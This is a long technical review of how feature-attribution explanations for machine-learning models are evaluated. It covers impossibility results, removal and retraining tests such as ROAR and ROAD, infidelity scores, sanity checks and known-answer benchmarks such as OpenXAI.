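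The attribution can also change when the model stays the same near 0.5. If the rising model had the value 3 at both −1 and 1, its attribution would be −3. So a positive attribution does not show that raising the feature raises the output, and an attribution of zero does not show that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite research on clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

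The gradient at 0.5 is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one, so it distinguishes them. For any smooth model, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood, but how small depends on the model. An applicant on £49,000 who used the gradient to predict the effect of a £10,000 raise would expect a gain of 20 points, but the real gain would be 2 because of the cap.

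Pairs like the rising and falling models could seem contrived, so the paper also includes a result about averages, for very simple models such as f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 1/2. If the baseline averages zero and has an average square between 1/2 and 1, the attribution is positive only when a exceeds some number greater than 2. Its sign is therefore wrong for every a between 1/2 and 2, which covers 29 per cent of the models. This makes the attribution's sign an unreliable guide to the slope's sign, but the attribution still contains the information needed to find the slope. A user who knew the formula and the baseline could work out a from the attribution and get the slope right every time.

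### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since real training might never produce the troublesome models. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 objects). On each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME.

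To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time to 20 values within a tenth of its range on either side and recorded the model's output. The experiment had two tasks:

- In the recourse task, the user has to decide whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher average output.
- In the spurious-feature task, the user has to decide whether the output reacts strongly to the feature, where "strongly" means more than in 80 per cent of comparable cases. An example is checking whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray.

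The team varied the threshold at which an attribution counts as a "yes" and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. On this plot, called an ROC curve, random guessing falls on the diagonal.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but not all. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing. This version of LIME added small random noise to the input instead of switching features on and off, which makes it similar to C-LIME. The methods that did well on tabular data were therefore the ones that add noise near x or take the slope at x, which fits a task about small changes.

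The rule for reading the attributions may have put the other two methods at a disadvantage. In the recourse task, a high attribution was taken to mean that the feature should be raised. The refused loan applicant's income has an attribution of −20 because it is below the typical £40,000, yet a higher income would still raise the score. A user who knows the baseline can divide −20 by the income difference of −10 and get the correct slope of 2, but the experiment did not make this correction. That could explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline, which was the average input in the tabular data, than with a baseline of minimum values. No input lies below the minimum, so the difference from that baseline is never negative and cannot reverse the sign. The theorem allows the user any rule, including this correction, so the objection applies only to the experiments.

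The experiments also show that querying the model directly can take far fewer evaluations than SHAP. Finding the right answer in the recourse task took 20 evaluations per feature, or 200 for ten features. To explain one tabular prediction, SHAP averaged over 100 background samples and 500 subsets of features, which can take 50,000 evaluations.

For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that direct queries work. Suppose the output cannot change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random queries has perfect specificity and

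sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

### Useful advice cannot always be stable

A refused applicant wants advice that works, and it seems fair to give nearly identical applicants nearly identical advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can guarantee both for every model. The paper treats an attribution as a direction in which to change the input. An attribution provides recourse if moving the input in that direction leads to an outcome good enough for the user, whenever one is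 within reach. Robustness here means continuity, so the attribution must not jump when the input changes gradually.

A conflict already arises for the function f(x) = x². Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right works if (x + 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≥ −0.75. Moving left works if x ≤ 0.75. The attribution must therefore be negative for every x below −0.75 and positive for every x above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though moving either way would work.

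SmoothGrad gives 2x for this function, which is perfectly stable but gives the user no information at x = 0. Counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem of being informative but unstable. If a model rejects every point inside a circle, the nearest accepted point is always straight outwards from the centre. A user who follows that advice will be accepted, but two users on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are.

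The same failure occurs in a photo checker that rejects photos with too little contrast, measured as the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background. For one rejected photo, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel zero. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive value, but following that explanation would brighten the whole picture and leave the contrast unchanged. The user could have fixed the photo by darkening the background.

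The conflict does not arise if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest counterfactual then both works and changes continuously. The bank's formula meets this condition even with the income cap, because the score rises with income and then levels off. But the condition is restrictive, and Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise for most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared term.

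The paper argues that the jumps matter even though the inputs with two equally near counterfactuals have a total volume of zero, because everyone close to such an input has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. If a user has to choose between advice that works and advice that is stable, the paper favours advice that works. It also suggests giving people all the directions that work, because a set of options can change gradually even when the single best option jumps.

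### Correlated features and retrained models

Retraining can also change an explanation, even when the applicant and the data stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, for example by their average absolute SHAP value. They show that a ranking cannot have all of the following properties when features are correlated. Two of the names have special meanings in their paper:

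- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for it is larger.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.)

Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, and one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces one that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model puts the ratio first, so no complete ranking can be both stable and faithful. The researchers checked this proof in the proof assistant Lean.

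It is harder to show that such pairs of models exist. If two features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, swapping them inside a trained model gives another model that is just as accurate, with the attributions swapped too. Real features are seldom perfectly interchangeable, but 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets in the paper's survey had unstable rankings.

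How unevenly attributions are divided between correlated features depends on the type of model. Lasso, a form of linear regression that drops features, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and give the others zero. In a random forest, the attributions of equivalent features approach each other as the number of trees grows. For gradient-boosted trees, the basic theory predicts that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much attribution as the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 this is 5.3. In trials with the XGBoost software, the trees split on one feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the other, depending on the depth of the trees. The paper presenting this theory adds a correction and describes such formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

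The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their SHAP values, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores and reduces reversals to below 1 per cent. The averages describe well what the training procedure tends to produce. They are less suitable for the applicant, who was refused by one particular model. If that model relies on income and not on the debt ratio, an explanation that divides the credit equally between the two is wrong about that model.

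The theorem is no help in choosing between SHAP and another attribution method, because it applies to both. A faithful explanation should change when a retrained model relies on different features. (The paper also misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both.)

### When a single explanation is informative

An explanation can be correct and still reveal almost nothing about the model beyond one prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of models that the user considers possible. The prediction at an input x₀ rules out the models that predict something different there, and the explanation then rules out those that would have had a different explanation. The explanation is informative if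 the remaining set is simpler than the set left by the prediction alone.

They measure this with Rademacher complexity. Suppose n inputs are drawn at random and each is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The complexity of a set of functions is how well the best function in the set can match the labels, averaged over many draws. An explanation is informative if it makes this number strictly smaller.

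The gradient is as informative as possible for linear models, because the prediction and the gradient at one point determine the whole function, but it isn't informative at all for differentiable functions in general. Any such function can be adjusted within a tiny region around x₀ to have the required gradient without changing its values at the n random inputs, so learning the gradient doesn't reduce how well functions in the set can match random labels.

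The other results follow the same pattern. In the table, an anchor is a rule such as "income below £35,000 and debt above £5,000", and its precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that get the same decision as x₀. A weak counterfactual is any input that gets a different decision from x₀, and a strong counterfactual also comes with a guarantee that no input closer to x₀ does.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
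|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | No case given | A decision tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
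| Strong counterfactual | No case given | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Strong counterfactuals and perfect anchors are informative for such large sets because they describe a whole region where the decision stays the same. Practical software usually searches for a nearby input with a different decision but does not guarantee that it is the nearest, so it returns a weak counterfactual. A gradient explanation also becomes informative for every differentiable function with a bounded gradient if the developer adds a guarantee limiting how quickly the gradient can change within a stated distance of x₀.

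Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are hardly suitable for audits or for high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act. Whether they are suitable depends on what the auditor needs. Their definition of an informative explanation concerns what it reveals about the model's behaviour on other inputs, so an explanation can fail this standard while being right about the case at hand. For example, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution relative to its average, but it is not informative if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. This matters to an auditor who wants to find discrimination across thousands of applicants, but it may not matter to an applicant who wants to know how one score came about.

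The positive results are also weaker than they seem. Any reduction in complexity counts, however small, and measuring its size is left to future work. A deep network might meet the condition on gradients and still be so irregular that one gradient reveals very little.

### Room for conditional rankings

Most of these theorems concern the worst case in a large class of models, but a bank has one model and usually knows something about it. If the bank knows that the score never falls as income rises, it can rule out the falling model in the example, and the user can answer the question about income without any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a class restricted in this way. They recommend defining the task exactly and choosing or designing a method that solves it directly. Sarpong and Commey, who also tie the choice of method to the user's question, offer a ten-item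 checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution.

Mathematics does support some rankings once the question is fixed. If an applicant asks whether a small rise in income would help, a few direct queries to the model are better than SHAP or Integrated Gradients, and so is the gradient if the model is smooth. If the question is how to divide the 38-point gap between the applicant and the typical borrower among the features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are better because their attributions add up to the gap, a property called completeness. If the applicant wants to know what to change to get a different decision, a method guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual will give advice that works whenever such a change is within reach, while SmoothGrad can return zero.

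These rankings depend on conditions that users cannot always check. A user can easily find out that a model is an ensemble of trees, which rules out the gradient, and use queries instead. Finding out how quickly a deep network's gradient changes is much harder. Developers can limit this change during training, and Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature, but a customer who rents a model has to rely on what the vendor says about its curvature.

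Fixing the task also doesn't guarantee that any available method will be good at it. Bilodeau and colleagues fixed the task, the data and the networks in their image experiments, and none of the five attribution methods did clearly better than guessing.

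## Scoring explanations when the right answer is unknown

In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, anyone could find the right answers by querying the model. Most comparisons have no such answers. For example, nobody knows how much each pixel of a photograph contributed to a network's prediction. Researchers therefore use indirect scores. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use scores computed without human judges, and sorted the scores into 41 groups.

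### Removal tests

The best-known scores come from removal tests, which delete features and watch the prediction. The usual procedure, often just called deletion, has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a fill-in value, such as zero, and query the model.
3. Do the same with the top two features, then the top three, and so on.
4. Plot the prediction against the number of features removed and take the area under the curve.

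If the explanation has found the features that matter, the prediction falls quickly and the area is small. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, write the area as an average over L steps,

deletion score = (1/L) × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_L)]

where x_k is the input with its k top features replaced. The test can also start from the bottom of the ranking. A good explanation then keeps the prediction high for a long time, so a large area is better. Papers call the two orders MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first).

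A related test, insertion, starts with every feature replaced and restores the top features first. Restoring the top 30 per cent of an image gives the same picture as removing the bottom 70 per cent, so insertion is LeRF deletion run backwards. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, leaves out LeRF for this reason and reports the insertion area minus the MoRF area.

The fill-in value can decide which explanation scores better. Suppose a bank applicant earns £45,000, owes £2,000 and has ten years in the job, for a score of 156 points. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 90 for income, −6 for debt and 40 for years, so the ranking is income, years, debt. With the typical applicant as the baseline (£40,000, £8,000 and five years, for 108 points), the attributions are 10 for income, 18 for debt and 20 for years, so the ranking is years, debt, income. The table shows the score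 as the test removes the features in each order.

| Fill-in value | Ranking tested | Score after 1, 2 and 3 removals | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Income, years, debt | 66, 26, 32 | 41.3 |
| Zero | Years, debt, income | 116, 122, 32 | 90.0 |
| Typical applicant | Income, years, debt | 146, 126, 108 | 126.7 |
| Typical applicant | Years, debt, income | 136, 118, 108 | 120.7 |

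Each attribution wins when the test fills in the attribution's own baseline. Removing the least relevant features first gives the same two winners.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for all linear models. When the deletion test fills in zeros, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image, score best. When the test adds uniform noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad score best. The first group returns the weights times the input (w times x), and the second returns only the weights (w).

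Deletion rankings for real networks depend just as much on the fill-in. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 image classifier with 11 fill-ins, including noise, single colours and shuffled patches, and the ranking varied greatly between them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the same two methods consistently scored best on deletion, but which of the two came first depended on the fill-in.

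### Infidelity and sensitivity

A removal test uses only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that also uses the sizes of the attributions. Let φ be the attributions, measured per unit of each feature, and let I be a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. Then

infidelity = E_I [ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

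Here I·φ is the drop in the prediction implied by the attributions, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so an explanation scores better when it accurately predicts how much the output will change.

The explanation that predicts best depends on I. For f = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), two possible explanations are the gradient, (3, 2), and the average gradient on the line from zero, (1.5, 1). The average gradient is Integrated Gradients before multiplying by the input.

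| Explanation | Infidelity when one feature at a time goes to zero | Infidelity when both go to zero together |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (3, 2) | 0 | 36 |
| Average gradient (1.5, 1) | 9 | 0 |

When both features go to zero, for example, the gradient implies a drop of 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, but the real drop is 6, so the squared error is (12 − 6)² = 36.

Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of this. The gradient is optimal when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features, occlusion when they set one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values when they use a particular mix of feature subsets. For occlusion and Shapley values, the optimal φ must be multiplied by the input to give the method's scores. If I is always the difference from one fixed baseline, every complete method gets a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey point out that some evaluations measure faithfulness by completeness,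 a test that complete methods pass trivially.

The second score from the same paper measures stability:

max-sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x

Lower max-sensitivity is better, but a constant explanation gets a perfect score, so the measure is useful only together with a measure of faithfulness. Improving one need not worsen the other. On images of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad had a lower max-sensitivity than the plain gradient (0.23 against 0.86) and a lower infidelity (1.84 against 4.12).

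There is some evidence that explanations with low infidelity help people. Yeh and colleagues trained one network to rely on a picture and another to rely on the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to use explanations to work out which one a network relied on. People were right 88 per cent of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, against 47 to 53 per cent with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. However, the researchers had defined I as the removal of the left or right half of the image, and those halves held the picture and the caption, which were the two possible answers. A user who doesn't know the possible answers in advance can't choose I as well.

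### Altered inputs and retraining

The most common objection to removal tests is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A network trained only on intact photographs may fail on one with half its pixels greyed out because the image is unusual, even if those pixels were unimportant.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information remained.

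The distortion also differs between models. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that removing random image patches changed a ResNet-50's predictions much sooner than a vision transformer's. A removal test may therefore be more misleading for one architecture than for another, even with the same fill-in.

Insertion is especially likely to test the model on images unlike its training data, because it starts with an image that consists entirely of fill-in. Picard and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion gave a more stable ranking across fill-ins, but they think this is because it favours whichever methods make the image recognisable again in the fewest steps. As a precaution, Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels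 in the deletion test, though the test then doesn't assess the order of the rest.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy was ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains five networks from scratch at each level, and measures their accuracy. ROAR rates a method as best if its removals reduce accuracy most. In a check on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, a removal test without retraining made the worst possible ranking look good, because accuracy fell quickly. With ROAR, accuracy for the same ranking stayed level until the informative features were removed.

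On three large image datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

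Retraining creates two new problems. The first is that the retrained network is no longer the model somebody wanted to explain. If a bank's data contained income twice and its model used only the first copy, a correct explanation would rank that copy first. But a model retrained without it could use the second copy and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as the test removes more features. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their benchmark because they think it measures which features are informative in the data rather than which features the model uses.

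The second problem is that the pattern of deleted pixels can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good explanation marks the object. Removing those pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained network can read the answer from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, and the good explanation gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on the removal patterns alone and reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one method, compared with 85 per cent on the full images. A random pattern contains no such clue. This may partly explain why ordinary methods did worse than random in ROAR, although Hooker and colleagues used different datasets.

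### Less visible fill-ins

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes deleted pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

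The new fill-in made the rankings of eight methods much more consistent. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
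| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, the combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods in one removal order and best in the other. With the new fill-in, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining then made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD skips it and needs less than 1 per cent of ROAR's computing time.

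But two tests can agree and both be wrong. ROAD also fills in deleted pixels by averaging their neighbours, which removes less information than using a fixed colour. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging restores an isolated deleted pixel almost unchanged. This probably puts methods that scatter their top pixels at a disadvantage. The same formula can't be used on a loan application, because income and debt have no neighbouring pixels to average.

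A generative model could fill the deleted regions more realistically, but Picard and colleagues object that it may put back what the test was supposed to remove. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow. The prediction then doesn't change, so a correct explanation gets a bad score.

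They propose making a separate fill-in for each model instead. An optimiser searches for an image that produces zeros in the layer just before the output, so that the network has nothing to base a prediction on. In their tests, this fill-in removed more information than the usual ones and stayed closer to the training data. The search may not find the best such image, and scores are hard to compare between models because each model gets its own fill-in. Doing better on these two criteria also doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is right.

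Another option, for models that process their input as a sequence of pieces, is to leave pieces out. *READ* reports results both with deleted regions replaced by the average of the video clip and with those regions left out of the sequence. Leaving them out needs no fill-in but shortens the sequence. The breast MRI study adopted attention masking, which stops a transformer from using the removed parts, and describes it as the most principled of the replacements tested. Attention masking is not available for other kinds of network.

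Another fix is to change the model used for scoring. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant of ROAR called Eval-X, which trains a stand-in model on images with a random half of the pixels masked. Because the masks are random, the stand-in can't learn to infer the class from their shape, but it is still not the model whose predictions the user wants explained.

Even with a realistic fill-in, a network may give an altered image the same prediction as the original but compute it differently internally, and a test that compares only outputs can't detect this. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises this problem and studies it by optimising explanations directly for the insertion score and then examining the network's hidden layers.

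### When a test shares a method's assumptions

The perturbation experiment by Han and colleagues also provides evidence about removal tests. Zeroing features favoured methods such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, while perturbing them with Gaussian noise favoured the gradient and SmoothGrad. The pattern held for a neural network with three hidden layers as well as for simpler models. Han and colleagues averaged the noise results over many random draws, so an unusual draw is unlikely to explain the pattern.

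A benchmark that deletes features by setting them to zero therefore partly measures whether a method was also designed around zeros. The same can happen with text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that the Value Zeroing method should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion if the score is the change in predicted probability, because the method directly measures the effect of zeroing features. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class flips, which may weaken this advantage.

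Some methods are built to do well on a particular test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the insertion and deletion areas and evaluates it by the difference between them, so high scores are to be expected. The paper also varies the alteration and uses a separate score, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. These checks are more informative because they differ from what the method optimises.

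Removal tests can still be useful. If a user wants to know what happens when words disappear from a text, a test that deletes words measures that, and a method that does well on it deserves some credit. The result is most informative when a method does badly on a test that alters inputs the same way the method does, for example if LIME, with too few samples, ranked features badly in a test that switches them on and off. Doing well on such a test is little evidence that the method would do well with any other kind of alteration.

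### Randomised models and random labels

Another approach is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses two such tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. An explanation that looks the same after either change can't be describing what the network learned.

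The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps barely changed, however many layers were random. These maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the maps remained similar after randomisation, and the outline of a bird was still visible. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible even if the gradients are meaningless. Someone who displays only absolute values could therefore mistake a map from a randomised network for a real explanation.

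In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the failures may come from the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights it, and a map for a random network may too. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the shape. In another, each image showed two objects side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different.

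The evidence shows that a failure on ordinary images counts less against a method than it seemed, but it consists mainly of example maps for a few simple tasks, so it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable. Gevaert and colleagues also found that the sanity check's results varied considerably across eight image datasets. Passing isn't strong evidence for a method either. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass the redesigned tests, so those tests give no reason to prefer one to the other.

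### Testing the scores with dummy explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested 14 scores by applying them to nine real explanation methods and three dummies that ignore the model: a map of random numbers, a Sobel edge filter, and a Gaussian blob in the centre of the image. A score that measures faithfulness should put all three dummies near the bottom. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

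| Scores | Expected result for the dummies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (six scores) | All three rank low | No score ranked all three low on every network and dataset |
| Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity | Blob ranks first, the others low | As expected |
| Local Lipschitz estimate, another stability score | Blob ranks first, the others low | Sobel was among the best |
| Randomised weights and randomly chosen class | Sobel and blob rank low | As expected, but the random map could rank very well |
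| Complexity (three scores) | Blob ranks low, no prediction for the others | As expected |

Among the faithfulness scores, the random map ranked well on ResNet-50 under pixel flipping (the deletion test) and selectivity (a version that deletes whole patches). Under one of two scores called monotonicity, the blob ranked best on one dataset and worst on another. The random map did well on the randomisation scores because it changes every time, whether or not the model does.

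Stassin and colleagues also compared black, white, random and uniform fill-ins. For pixel flipping, the correlation between the results with different fill-ins was sometimes below 0.2. Selectivity was the exception, with correlations consistently above 0.85, yet it was one of the scores that the random map fooled. They recommend reporting results with several fill-ins, and their experiment suggests adding a random map as well, which costs very little. (LATEC, a larger image benchmark, also found disagreement among its 20 scores.)

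A dummy explanation can rank well even when the score isn't at fault. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre, as Yona and Greenfeld point out, so a blob there may cover many of the pixels that the network uses. Checking this would require a model built so that the right explanation is known in advance.

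## Benchmarks built so that the right answer is known

Researchers build known-answer benchmarks in two ways. In the first, they choose which features determine the label, generate thousands of synthetic examples by that rule and train an ordinary model on them. A good explanation should then pick out the features in the rule. In the second, they use a model whose computation they already know, either because they set a network's weights by hand or because the model is a formula simple enough to read. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) makes a similar distinction between known answers from synthetic data and those from interpretable models.

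XAI-Bench is an early example that uses synthetic tabular data. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) point out that exact Shapley values require averages that are hard to estimate from real data but easy to compute when the distribution is known. The benchmark can therefore measure how close a method comes to the true Shapley values. This helps check approximations of SHAP, but it penalizes methods designed to compute something else.

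### When the model doesn't follow the planted rule

An explanation should describe the model, but a planted rule describes only the data. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raise this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, for graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) give a version for tables in *OpenXAI*. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can learn to predict very accurately from C and D instead. A correct explanation of that model names C and D, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

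*DT+GNN* (2022) describes a network trained on graphs that contain either a small house shape or a cycle. The network predicted "house" if at least five nodes belonged to a house, and "cycle" otherwise. The answer key for the "cycle" class marks the nodes in the cycle, but the network did not use them, so a faithful explanation could not mark them. Another dataset in the paper requires telling nodes in a cycle from nodes in a binary tree. The key marks the whole cycle, although it was enough for the network to check whether a node's neighbours had exactly two links.

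Redundant evidence causes a related problem. If either of two shapes is enough for a label and a graph contains both, deleting one changes nothing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives this example and adds that a trivial explanation, such as always marking the nearest nodes, can score well even if it is unrelated to how the network made its prediction.

The objection applies more to some datasets than to others. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tested the answer keys of several published graph datasets and found that the planted links carried crucial information for the predictions, while the other links carried none. Like ROAR, the test trains the network further on altered inputs, so it can't show that the original network relied on the planted links.

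### A generator meant to rule out shortcuts

Agarwal and colleagues designed a data generator to meet Faber's objection. It works in four steps:

1. Place the centres of several clusters far apart. The default is ten clusters with 20 features, and each centre lies six units from zero along its own axis.
2. Scatter points around each centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature, so that the features vary independently within a cluster.
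3. For each cluster k, draw a mask m_k, which switches each feature on with a probability of 25 per cent, and a list of weights w_k between −1 and 1.
4. Label each point x according to the probability σ((m_k ⊙ w_k)·x), where ⊙ multiplies the mask and weights feature by feature, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability.

The mask gives the correct explanation for every point in the cluster. Because C no longer carries information about A, a model cannot replace one with the other without losing accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues formalize this as a theorem that the most accurate model possible on such data relies on the planted features in every cluster. They argue by contradiction that if it relied on different features, a model that used the planted ones would be more accurate.

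The theorem concerns the best possible model, which training rarely produces. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object in *XAI-Units* that the guarantee does not extend to imperfect models. In OpenXAI's tests on this data, the neural network was right 90.3 per cent of the time and the logistic regression 81.8 per cent. A logistic regression has a single set of coefficients, so it cannot reproduce ten different masks.

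Even for a perfect model, a correct explanation can also differ from the key. The first cluster is distinguished by its high value on the first feature. If the mask switches that feature off, its importance in the key is zero, yet the model may need it to identify a point's cluster and therefore which weights apply. A tiny change to the feature doesn't affect the prediction, so the gradient matches the key. Setting the feature to zero moves the point out of the cluster and can change the prediction, so occlusion may correctly give the feature nonzero importance.

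### Why SHAP scored close to random on HELOC

For real data, OpenXAI uses a model with a readable formula. The HELOC dataset contains the credit records of 9,871 homeowners who applied for a loan secured on their homes. The task is to predict from 23 features whether each applicant will repay. Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression, used its coefficients as the correct answer and explained 1,000 predictions. The table gives the figures from the 2024 revision of their paper. Feature agreement is the overlap in top features, averaged over lists of different lengths. The last column shows how much the predicted probability changes when random noise alters the features that the explanation ranks highest.

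| Method | Feature agreement | Rank correlation | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.291 | 0.046 |
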